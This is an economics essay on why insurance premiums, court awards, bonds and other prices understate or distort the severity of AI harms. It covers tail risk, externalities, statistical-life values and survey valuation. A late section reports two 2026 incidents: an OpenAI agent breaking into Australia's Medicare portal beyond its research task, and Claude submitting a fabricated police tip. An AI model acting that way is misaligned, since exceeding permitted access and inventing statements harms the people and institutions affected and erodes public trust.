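Chen considers five ways to game this arrangement. The company could split a risky action into smaller ones, choose the "safe" alternative for comparison after seeing the toll, spread actions across several accounts, use a model whose requests often fail before the insurer can price them, or declare a more reliable model than the one it runs. An earlier paper by Chen deals with the first two, and the new paper adds terms for the other three.

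The insurer pools a company's actions across accounts so that the company can't reduce its charges by spreading them out. In Chen's example, the first $100 of refunds in each account is free, and the insurer charges 50% of anything above that. A company that divides $1,000 of refunds equally among ten accounts pays nothing. If the insurer instead charges 50% of the combined total, the company pays $500 however it divides the refunds.

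Failed requests are closer to the problem with price labels, because an agent that achieves nothing also incurs no tolls. In Chen's tests, the average toll was about $7,131 per action, roughly five times the actual loss from a destructive action. Suppose a successful action is worth $1,350 to the company and a failed one costs it $500. The company then loses about $5,782 per action with a reliable model, after the toll, compared with $500 with a model that always fails. It would prefer the model that always fails unless the insurer charged at least $5,282 for each failure.

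The model in this example, Kimi-K2.5, failed all six runs in a pilot, but a larger test found a failure rate of about 36%. At that rate, the company would lose around $3,900 per action, which is still less than it would lose with the reliable model. The company would lose money in every case, so if it had a choice, it would presumably not run the agent on these terms.

For false declarations about the model, Chen derives the smallest penalty that works:

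penalty = gain from the false declaration / chance of detection

If a company can save $200 in tolls by falsely declaring a more reliable model, and the insurer has a 30% chance of finding out, the penalty must be at least $667 to remove the incentive to lie. This formula, the company's gain divided by the chance of detection, resembles the one in the economic theory of fines, which uses the harm instead of the gain. A developer who used these penalties as severity labels would be recording the incentive to lie rather than the severity of the harm.

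Chen proves that, with all the terms in place, none of the five strategies can leave a company better off than following the contract honestly. The proof assumes that the insurer can identify every account under the same control, that the company doesn't switch models partway through, and that every profitable false declaration has some chance of detection. If that chance is zero, no finite penalty is enough. The result doesn't cover other strategies, and Chen notes that a company could still try to influence the data the insurer uses to set the tolls.

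Chen also warns that a contract can resist gaming and still allow safety failures. The model includes an insurer and a company that may try to cheat the insurer, but not the outsiders whom the agent might harm. In the earlier example, a company could follow every term honestly while its agent chose B and cost 50,000 people $10 each. The contract would discourage this only if the tolls covered those losses, and an insurer that never expects to pay for the losses has little reason to include them in the tolls.

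## Why do prices understate rare catastrophes?

A catastrophe can be missing from price data simply because it hasn't happened yet. If a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, the chance that 20 years of records contain no example is:

(1 − 0.001)^20 ≈ 0.98

A developer would need about 690 years of records for an even chance of seeing the disaster at least once.

If a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion, its expected cost is $100 million a year. In 98% of possible 20-year records, the disaster never happens, so the average yearly cost is zero. In almost all the others it happens once, which makes the average $5 billion a year, 50 times too high. The average across all possible records is correct, but a developer has only one record.

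A record with no disasters also rules out only high annual probabilities. A disaster with a 14% chance each year would still have about a 5% chance of not happening in 20 years.

Data from many places can make up for a short history. If 95 nuclear reactors each had an independent 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a serious accident, there would be an 85% chance of at least one accident in 20 years. AI systems are less independent. Trout and colleagues report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so a thousand businesses could suffer the same failure on the same day. Pooling their records would add little information about how often that happens.

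AI records also go out of date quickly. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. The worst incidents have gone from an invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death lawsuits in 2025.

### Losses above the cap

When a large loss does happen, a policy limit can hide most of it. How much this matters depends on how heavy-tailed the losses are. A common model is the Pareto distribution, in which no loss is smaller than a minimum m, and the chance of a loss larger than x is:

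P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

The exponent α determines how quickly large losses become rare. If α is 1, a loss ten times as large is ten times as rare, and if α is 2, it is a hundred times as rare. The average loss is αm / (α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

To find the expected loss above a limit M, add up the chance that the loss reaches each further dollar:

∫ from M to ∞ of (m / x)^α dx = m^α × M^(1−α) / (α − 1)

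Dividing this by the average loss gives the share of expected loss above the limit:

share above the limit = (1 / α) × (m / M)^(α−1)

With a minimum loss of $10,000 and a limit of $10 million, the results are:

| α | Average loss | Share of expected loss above the limit | Losses that exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | $110,000 | 46% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.2 | $60,000 | 21% | 1 in 4,000 |
| 1.5 | $30,000 | 2% | 1 in 32,000 |
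| 2 | $20,000 | 0.05% | 1 in 1 million |

A small change in α makes a large difference. When α is 1.1, nearly half of the expected loss comes from the part of each loss that exceeds $10 million, yet a file of 1,000 claims has a 61% chance of containing no loss that large.

Real losses tend to follow a Pareto curve only above some threshold, if at all, so only the largest losses help to estimate α. A sample of 1,000 claims would give a standard error of only about 0.03 if every loss followed the same curve, but if only 25 are large enough to use and the estimate is 1.1, the 95% range runs from about 0.7 to 1.5. About 2% of the expected loss lies above the limit if α is 1.5, but the expected loss is infinite if α is 0.7. Lowering the threshold would supply more data, but from smaller losses that may follow a different curve.

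Estimates of economic disasters show the same problem. *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) studied falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The estimated exponent was 4.22 for falls of more than about 15%, but 2.36 for falls of more than 70%. The most extreme observations all came from Liberia, so a single country's collapse strongly influences estimates for the worst disasters.

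### Harms that nobody can pay for

A company's assets also limit what it pays. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) considers a person with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. The accident would cost that person the same as one that caused $30,000 of harm. If the person bought full insurance, 70% of the premium would cover losses that the victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's model, a risk-neutral person who could cause more harm than they can pay for buys no insurance, so there is no premium to use as a price label.

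The same problem weakens a payer's incentive to estimate harm correctly. Suppose a company with $100 million could spend $5 million to cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. That would reduce expected harm by $10 million a year, but the company's own expected loss by only $100,000. The company has little reason to spend the money, or even to find out whether the disaster would cost $10 billion or $100 billion.

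Limited liability protects shareholders in a similar way, because they can't lose more than they invested. A company can also put a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell finds that incentives to take care are stronger under a negligence rule, since a company that takes proper care pays nothing. But if a careful company caused a disaster, the price label would be zero.

Insurers can run out of money too, especially when losses are correlated. Suppose 1,000 customers each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, so the expected total loss is $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer with $20 million can pay every claim in more than 99.8% of years. If all the customers depend on one AI model and fail together, there is a 1% yearly chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected total is still $10 million, but when the failure happens, the insurer can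 pay each customer only $20,000. A price label based on that payout would record each $1 million loss as $20,000.

Insurers who foresee this will try to avoid it. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of upstream model providers until such losses become insurable. The exclusion would protect insurers but remove some of the largest AI failures from claims data. Insurers similarly withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Trout and colleagues put the direct losses of life and property from the attacks at $56 billion in 2026 dollars, out of about $150 billion in total economic losses, so even full payment for the direct losses would have covered just over a third of the total.

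The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the worst catastrophes may leave no working court to award damages. Human extinction would also leave no one to claim them. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from scenarios where compensation would not be feasible. If so, price labels based on compensation would miss most of the expected harm, however many records a developer collected.

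### Can the tail outweigh everything else?

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman argued that the rarest outcomes can dominate an estimate of expected loss. He starts with growth in consumption, meaning what people have available to use and enjoy. Suppose growth follows a bell curve, but economists have to estimate the curve's width from a limited number of observations.

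Allowing for that uncertainty turns the bell curve into a Student's t-distribution. The two look almost the same near the middle, but extreme falls in consumption are much more likely under the t-distribution. As the falls get larger and leave people with almost nothing, the value of an extra dollar rises faster than the probability of the fall shrinks, so the expected value of an extra dollar of future consumption is infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the expected value finite. Weitzman calls this result the "dismal theorem".

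An economist can remove the infinity by assuming that consumption can't fall below some minimum. Weitzman links this minimum to the value people place on avoiding death. The minimum is about 1% of current consumption if that value is 100 times yearly consumption, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. The expected value of an extra dollar is then finite but can be very large, and it depends on what Weitzman calls "artificial constraints or parameters that we really do not understand".

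Nordhaus replies that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. One is that the loss of wellbeing grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society that accepted this would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus also argues that evidence can limit the uncertainty. For example, ice-core data suggest that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by no more than about 12°C.

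The tail also has to be heavy enough, given how strongly people dislike risk. Nordhaus measures that dislike with a coefficient, which Weitzman suggests setting at 2. Nordhaus says that for a tail with a Pareto exponent of 3 to be heavy enough, the coefficient would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

This threshold seems to be one too high. Its formula uses the exponent of the probability density, which is one larger than the exponent of the cumulative distribution that Nordhaus estimated. Even after correcting for this, Nordhaus's lowest estimate, 2.31 with a standard error of 0.43, doesn't meet the theorem's condition at Weitzman's value of 2, but the margin is small. Data on past recessions and wars also can't include a catastrophe worse than any so far.

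Nordhaus seems right that an infinite expected loss is a poor guide to policy. But a weaker version of Weitzman's argument still holds, which Nordhaus calls weak tail dominance. In this version, the estimate eventually settles as one includes rarer events, but those events still strongly affect it. A price for a whole class of events, such as attacks on power grids, would then depend heavily on the worst attack the person setting the price was willing to consider.

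### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes making AI companies pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a disaster, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm is $2 billion, so each of the 100 receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

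The general formula for one person's punitive damages is:

punitive damages = N × (C_p / C_t) × (E_p / E_a)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. C_p is the person's compensation, and C_t is the total expected harm that courts could compensate. E_p measures how closely the person's injury is linked to the catastrophic risk. It equals 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. E_a is the average of E_p across all the compensable harms. In the example, each participant has 1% of the compensable harm and an average link to the risk, so the result is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million.

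The total award of $2.01 billion would be a misleading severity label for either harm. It is 201 times the harm the participants suffered and about 0.2% of the harm in the catastrophe. A developer could instead use the court's $1 trillion estimate, if the court published it. But that estimate would come from expert witnesses and a jury, and the payment would add no evidence that it was correct.

Weil accepts that the estimate would be difficult but replies that any policy to reduce AI risk needs one, at least implicitly. A jury would also know how the system had failed, which regulators writing rules in advance would not. This is a good argument for using the proposal to make companies more careful, but the award would still be a poor measure of severity.

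The scheme also depends on near misses. If there were only a 10% chance of a case like the clinical trial, the award would have to be $20 billion to keep the expected payment at $2 billion. At a 0.1% chance, it would have to be $2 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil acknowledges that the scheme works poorly when near misses are unlikely. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* adds that companies could eliminate near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk. It recommends giving heavy weight to the link between the two, which E_p measures.

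US law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to set them at many times the compensatory damages. In the example, they are 200 times as large. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change these rules.

### The nuclear model

Nuclear power has a system for losses too large for one company. Under the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, each US reactor site has $500 million of ordinary insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all 95 covered reactors contribute up to $158 million per reactor. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the total at $15.5 billion, or about $16.3 billion with a surcharge. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount, and Congress decides whether to provide relief beyond it.

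The premiums reflect only the risk to the first layer. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025. Dividing that by the $500 million of cover gives 0.22%, a rough upper estimate of the yearly chance that an average dollar of the cover is paid out. The second layer has no advance premium because operators contribute to it only after an accident. The government charges no market price for whatever it might pay beyond that.

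Economists' estimates of what the liability cap is worth to operators differ widely. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, fitted a curve to the premiums for the first $160 million of cover and the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident. They valued the cap at $60 million per reactor per year for the period before 1982. In a comment on that paper, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the value by a factor of four to ten, which would reduce it to between $6 million and $15 million.

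An earlier government estimate was much lower. The anti-nuclear group NIRS reports that the General Accounting Office, a federal watchdog, put the value at $317,000 to $403,000 per reactor a year, in 2001 dollars. The estimates cover different periods and are in dollars from different years, but those differences can't explain most of the gap. Researchers could use insurance prices for small accidents but had to make assumptions about large ones. If a developer used the estimates as price labels, the labels would mostly reflect those assumptions.

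The cap could also make the claims paid after a large accident a misleading measure of its harm. Earth Track, a website that criticises energy subsidies, calculates that even the lowest official estimate of the Fukushima accident's costs is more than 15 times the maximum US pool. Payments after a similar US accident would therefore cover less than 7% of the harm, unless Congress added more.

Trout and colleagues discuss a similar structure for AI, in which private insurance pays first, an insurer jointly owned by the leading AI developers pays second, and the government provides support for the largest losses. Friedman (2025) argues that AI firms should share liability for catastrophes, partly so that they monitor one another. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than nuclear reactors. If five developers each paid $158 million, the second layer would hold $790 million.

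Weil objects that copying Price–Anderson would relieve AI companies of the losses they most need to consider. Weil argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI. A possible answer is to charge companies for the government's protection. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory scheme in which the government covers such risks and sets fees by surveying experts, including the developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted.

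This method gives experts a reason to answer honestly, but honest experts can still share a mistake. The fees would also combine severity with probability, as premiums do. Separate survey answers about severity would be more useful as labels, though they would still be expert estimates rather than market prices.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Catastrophe bonds let investors take on risks that are too large for insurers. Reti and Weil (2026) propose such bonds for AI in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets. An AI developer would pay them a yearly coupon, similar to an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe happened, some or all of the investors' money would go towards paying for the damage. If not, the investors would get it back.

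Three kinds of event could trigger a payment. A court award would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources without permission, would be faster but might not match the harm. Total AI losses across the industry above a set level would avoid disputes about which company was responsible, but could weaken each company's incentive to be safe.

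Investors would price the bond like this:

yearly coupon = expected loss + risk multiple × expected loss

Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. Multiples for existing catastrophe bonds have been roughly 2 to 5, and investors demand more when a risk is new or poorly understood. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the bonds could hold $350 million to $500 million.

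The 2% is an assumption, and a market price might not reveal the right figure. A 12% coupon is consistent with an expected loss of 2% and a multiple of 5, or 4% and a multiple of 2. The multiple may be especially high for AI, because a catastrophe would probably also lower AI share prices, so investors would lose money on both at once. Reti and Weil would also add a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. This may encourage safer behaviour, but that part of the price would only repeat the index score.

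A single bond would contain little information about the severity of the worst catastrophes, because its size caps the payout, as a policy limit does. A $500 million bond would run out at half the property damage that counts as catastrophic under California's law.

A series of bonds could do better, because the gap between their coupons would show how heavy the market thought the tail was. Suppose one bond pays out when industry losses exceed $1 billion and another when they exceed $10 billion. If the market put the chance of the first at 1% a year, the chance of the second would be about 0.08% for a Pareto exponent of 1.1 and about 0.03% for an exponent of 1.5. But investors would have to tell 0.08% from 0.03%, and uncertainty about the risk multiple could easily affect the coupon more than that difference.

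Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would be informative, because it would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assumed. But it could equally mean that investors didn't understand the product. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies know far more about their systems than investors do, and that somebody would still have to do the expensive work of assessing the risk before a sale. According to AI Frontiers, which published the proposal, Reti runs a startup that quantifies AI risk, and so has a commercial interest in such work.

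*AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes similar bonds for present-day AI failures, such as unpredictable behaviour, rather than existential threats. Investors would have more incidents to learn from, so the prices might eventually become better evidence about ordinary harm. No bond price could reflect the risk of human extinction, because investors would have no financial reason to charge more for a risk that would leave nobody to receive the payment.

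## Whose losses never get a price?

Many losses much smaller than a catastrophe also have no price, because the people who suffer them took no part in any deal that could have set one. Economists call such a loss an externality, meaning that the person who caused it neither suffers it nor pays for it.

The Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou described the problem in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was a railway whose engines throw sparks that damage the woods beside the track. If the railway doesn't have to pay for the trees, its fares cover coal and wages but not the fire damage. The remedy now named after Pigou is a tax equal to the harm. Such a tax would make an excellent severity label, but as with Hanson's fines, an official would have to estimate the harm first.

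Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that the two sides can solve the problem themselves if bargaining costs nothing. Suppose an AI company saves $400,000 a year by skipping a safety check, and this costs another business $1 million a year. If the law lets the company skip the check, the other business can pay it $600,000 to run the check, and both are better off. If the law gives the other business a right to the check, the company would have to pay at least $1 million to skip it, so it runs the check.

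The company behaves the same way under both laws, but neither produces a reliable price label. The payment under the first law could be anything between $400,000 and $1 million, depending on who bargains better, and nobody pays anything under the second.

Bargaining usually costs something, as Coase stressed. Suppose the same $1 million loss falls on 100,000 people at $10 each, and it costs $15 to find each person and sign them up. Organising them would cost $1.5 million, more than they stand to lose. Each person also has a reason to let the others pay, because the check would protect everyone. So there is no deal, and the only figure in anyone's accounts is the $400,000 the company saved.

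### Losses that leave no payment behind

Some victims have no contract with whoever harmed them. A hospital that buys an AI system for its patient records can negotiate a refund or a capped payment for errors, but a patient whose allergy the system omits has no agreement with the supplier. If the patient doesn't sue, the only recorded price for the error may be the hospital's refund.

Other losses, such as $10 a person, are too small to be worth claiming. Class actions can combine such claims, but only if somebody notices that thousands of small losses have the same cause.

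Losses can also go unpriced because victims can't prove what caused them. Suppose a chatbot's bad health advice raises its users' chance of an illness from 10% to 11%. Among 100,000 users, 11,000 fall ill instead of 10,000. Nobody can tell which 1,000 would otherwise have stayed well, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular patient's illness is 1 in 11. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. If these statistics were the only evidence, all 11,000 patients would lose their cases, and the 1,000 extra illnesses would have a price of zero.

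If the advice instead raised the chance of illness to 21%, the probability that it caused any one patient's illness would be 52%. All 21,000 patients who fell ill could then win, including the 10,000 who would have fallen ill anyway, so the price would be nearly twice the harm instead of far too low.

People who do not yet exist can't sue, buy insurance or bargain. Someone alive today has to value their losses for them, usually by discounting, which means reducing future sums by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. A $1 million harm in 100 years is worth about $138,000 today at a 2% discount rate and about $7,600 at 5%, so the choice of rate alone changes the label by a factor of about 18.

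Damage to shared goods, such as trust in a public service or the reliability of information online, has no obvious claimant. If a fake article defames someone, that person may be able to sue, but nobody can sue over the fact that readers now have to doubt every other article a little more.

### The Log4j flaw

Log4j is a free tool that programs use to record what they do. *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, a report by Ellis and Bollampalli on free and open-source software, describes how an update in 2013 introduced a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Nobody noticed it for eight years. In November 2021, a researcher emailed the small group of volunteers who maintained the tool. By then, companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had built it into their software, and billions of machines were potentially at risk.

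A bounty works best when the organisation that pays it would also suffer the harm. Suppose 10,000 companies depend on a free tool maintained by volunteers, and a flaw in it would cost each company $50,000, or $500 million in total. The volunteers have no sales revenue to pay a bounty from. A company acting alone would pay at most $50,000 to learn of the flaw, which is 0.01% of the total harm. It might well pay nothing, because a fix that anyone else pays for would be free to every company.

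Pooling money could help, but the companies can't bid for the safety of a component they don't know they depend on. Ellis and Bollampalli report that there was no master list of the applications that contained Log4j, and that most users had no idea whether theirs did.

CVSS worked better here than a bounty could have, because the flaw received the maximum score of 10 without anyone having to pay. But an equally exploitable flaw in a program with ten users would also score 10.

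Claims data would have a different problem. Attacks followed the announcement, but Ellis and Bollampalli say a coordinated effort by volunteers, companies and governments appears to have prevented the worst outcomes. Any insurance claims therefore reflect only the damage that remained after thousands of people had worked to contain it. No insurer would have received a claim for the evenings the volunteers lost to the flaw.

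### Two AI incidents from 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found a way to run commands on the server for Medicare's statistics portal without an account or password. It read parts of internal files, listed others and created a small test file.

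OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records, personal information or passwords, deleted any data or kept its access. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) describes the portal as largely non-sensitive and used by researchers for aggregated figures. At a press conference covered in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

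The government's response probably cost more than the damage to the server. OpenAI had documented the breach by August 12 but did not tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a public tip-off inbox. Security staff then investigated overnight, and the government set up a task force, commissioned a review and began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms. If 50 officials spent a month on this at $10,000 each, their time alone would cost $500,000.

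The Medicare breach seems to have led to no fine, criminal charge or compensation claim by early December. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that OpenAI apologised and offered to support the government's work with credits from a $1 billion fund. That fund helps protect essential services generally, and most of the money so far has gone to work in the US. The $1 billion is therefore not a price for the breach, but software that searched news stories for the sum attached to each incident could easily record it as one.

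The government said it would pursue charges if it could, but existing law may not apply. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that an AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't have intent or knowledge. Hattie expects it would be very difficult for a prosecutor to prove that a person or company had the required state of mind about something the agent did without direction. In November, the government announced plans for a regulator with the power to impose "significant penalties". This breach has no price label, but if Parliament agrees to the plans, an identical breach in a few years could have one in the millions.

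The second incident did even less direct damage. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the tip form, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and left the name and contact fields blank, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026).

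The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed it had never reached investigators. There is no sign of a payment, fine or claim in this case either. The police department still objected, saying that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators working to secure answers".

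Neither incident seems to have produced a price, even though the usual obstacles were absent. Each company was rich, had identified itself as responsible and had described what happened. Because the direct harm in both incidents was small, they are better evidence that incidents rarely lead to a payment than that prices miss large harms.

People could still judge severity without a price. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that the false tip and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than cybersecurity incidents the company had reported earlier. This is a company's assessment of its own conduct, but the facts the police confirmed are consistent with it.

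The two incidents may have damaged trust. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* quotes an OpenAI executive telling Australian lawmakers that the company has "work to do to rebuild trust with the Australian people". The attack may also have damaged trust in Medicare, which had done nothing to provoke it. One false tip to the police site makes little difference, but a steady stream would force staff to check more tips for each real lead, as happened to curl's developers with bug reports. A witness's genuine tip might then wait longer for an answer, and nobody would know what harm the delay had caused.

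An incident can also deserve attention for reasons other than harm. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that the breach mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. A triage system that ranked incidents by monetary loss, or even by an accurate measure of severity, would have put this one near the bottom.

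### When income sets the price

Even when losses get a price, the same injury can be priced differently for different people. Compensation for a serious injury usually includes lost earnings. Suppose an accident leaves two 30-year-olds unable to work for the 35 years until they retire. One earns $200,000 a year and the other $25,000. Before discounting, their lost earnings are $7 million and $875,000, an eightfold difference for the same injury. A retired person with that injury would get nothing for lost earnings.

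The US government's fund for victims of the September 11, 2001 attacks based its awards partly on what each victim would have earned, and subtracted payments such as life insurance. Awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the fund, later recommended that any similar programme pay every family the same amount.

Earnings forecasts can also perpetuate discrimination. For a child with no work history, experts have sometimes used average earnings for people of the same sex or race, which lowers the damages for groups that earn less. California banned such reductions in 2019. A model trained on older awards could still learn the reductions, much as the health algorithm learned from unequal spending on patients.

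### The value of a statistical life

US regulators use a different method to decide how much a safety rule may cost. They don't ask what a particular person's life is worth. They estimate what people would pay for a small reduction in their risk of death, then divide:

value of a statistical life = amount each person would pay / reduction in each person's risk

If 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying from some hazard, and each would pay $142 to remove it, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. This is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million. At the current value, a road safety rule that prevents 50 deaths a year is worth up to $710 million a year, before counting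 injuries.

The evidence comes mainly from wages. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that safety is a significant factor when people choose jobs and products. If a job with an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,420 more than a similar but safer job, the implied value is again $14.2 million. That doesn't mean anyone would accept $14.2 million for certain death.

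This figure is useful for severity labels mainly because it applies even when nobody has paid anything. The two deaths in the lawsuit over an OpenAI chatbot would count as $28.4 million, about 105 times the $270,000 token transfer.

Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. US Department of Transportation (2011) guidance used an income elasticity of 0.55, meaning a 10% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by about 5.5%. If the same elasticity held between people, that value would be about 3.5 times as high (10^0.55) for someone with ten times another person's income. In 2013 the department raised the elasticity to 1, which would make the ratio ten.

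The department uses the elasticity only to update the national average as the country gets richer, and it applies the same value to everyone in the US. One reason is practical, because a crash barrier protects whoever drives into it. The other is fairness, because separate values would justify spending more on safety in rich areas than in poor ones.

Attempts to value lives differently by age have been short-lived. In 2003, the Environmental Protection Agency dropped an alternative calculation that valued the lives of people over 70 at 37% less than those of younger adults, after protests about a "senior death discount". The Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value children's lives at twice the adult figure, but returned to one value for all ages in February 2026.

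Sunstein argued against the single value in *Valuing Life: A Plea for Disaggregation* (2004). Suppose a rule adds $100 to the price of a product and removes a 1-in-100,000 risk of death. The rule passes a cost-benefit test that values the extra safety at $142 a person, but a poor customer who would have paid only $40 for it is worse off by their own judgement. This objection is serious when the people at risk pay for the protection, but weaker when an AI system harms outsiders, because others would pay for the safeguards.

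A national average also covers only one country. With an income elasticity of 1, a country with a tenth of US income would have a value of a statistical life of $1.42 million. An AI system that served both countries and used each one's own figure would treat one American death as equal to ten deaths in the poorer country.

### Pricing what nobody sells

The value of a statistical life is a shadow price, an estimated money value for something that has no market price. The main argument for shadow prices is that people trade off money against things like safety anyway, and often do it badly. Tengs and Graham (1996), in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving*, compared the costs of 185 US measures such as medical screening and pollution controls. They estimated that moving the same money to the most cost-effective measures could save about 60,000 more lives a year.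 Leaving a harm out of the calculation has the same effect as giving it a price of zero.

Economists can estimate the value of safety from wages and the value of quiet from house prices. But no market shows what people would pay to protect a coastline they will never visit, so economists use surveys. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, Carson, Mitchell and colleagues asked US households what they would pay for a plan to prevent another such spill. The median household would pay $31. Multiplied by about 91 million households, this came to $2.8 billion, nearly three times the roughly $1 billion for which Exxon had settled with the state and federal governments.

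In 1993, a panel including the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow concluded that such surveys could be reliable enough for courts to use as a starting point, if researchers followed strict guidelines. One guideline was to check that people would pay more to prevent more damage.

Many surveys fail that check. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked separate groups what they would pay to cover oil ponds that killed 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. The implied payment per bird fell from 4 cents to less than a twentieth of a cent. A price label based on the survey could therefore value one bird at 90 times as much as another, depending only on how many birds the question mentioned.

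Questions about human lives have a similar problem. Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of Insensitivity to Quantity in Valuation of Public Goods*, found no effect from a tenfold change in the number of lives saved. Hammitt and Graham (1999) reviewed surveys about the risk of death and found that answers usually rose much less than proportionally with the reduction in risk. If people would pay $50 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death and the same to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk, the first answer values a statistical life at $500,000 and the second at $5 million.

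Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999) argued that people who answer these questions are expressing an attitude, not reporting a price. They picture one bird covered in oil, and the dollar figure they give reflects how upset that image makes them. Mock juries similarly agreed on how outraged they were but not on how many dollars to award.

Defenders of these surveys reply that some of the failures come from bad questions. The bird survey also told people that the deaths were "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" of the bird population, and people could reasonably see little difference between those. Richard Carson, who worked on the Exxon Valdez study, found in a 1997 review that most surveys did show people willing to pay more for larger benefits. But a training label needs to rise by roughly the right amount, and $88 instead of $80 would count as paying more.

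Asking what people would pay to avoid a harm also assumes that they have no right to be free of it, a problem that goes back to Coase. If they do have that right, the question should be how much money they would need to receive to accept the harm. Horowitz and McConnell (2002) reviewed 45 studies and found that the amount people required was on average about seven times the amount they would pay. People whose records or websites an AI agent breaks into presumably have the right, so labels based on what they would pay would be too low.

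### Values that may not reduce to money

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to measuring all value by price. She argues that people value things in different ways, only some of which resemble how a customer values a product. We use tools, but we owe other people respect, and we love our friends. In her view, someone who asks how much a friend is worth misunderstands friendship.

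Anderson also disputes the evidence from wages. A miner may take a dangerous job because a family depends on the pay and there is no other work nearby. In that case the extra $1,420 reflects how few choices the miner had, and economists shouldn't read it as the value the miner places on life. For public questions such as safety and the environment, Anderson wants citizens to debate reasons with one another instead of having economists add up what each would pay in private.

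Some people who take these surveys seem to agree. They refuse to name a sum, or answer zero because they think the polluter should pay. Researchers usually try to identify and remove these "protest" answers. Otherwise, a harm that people found too serious to price would look like one they didn't care about.

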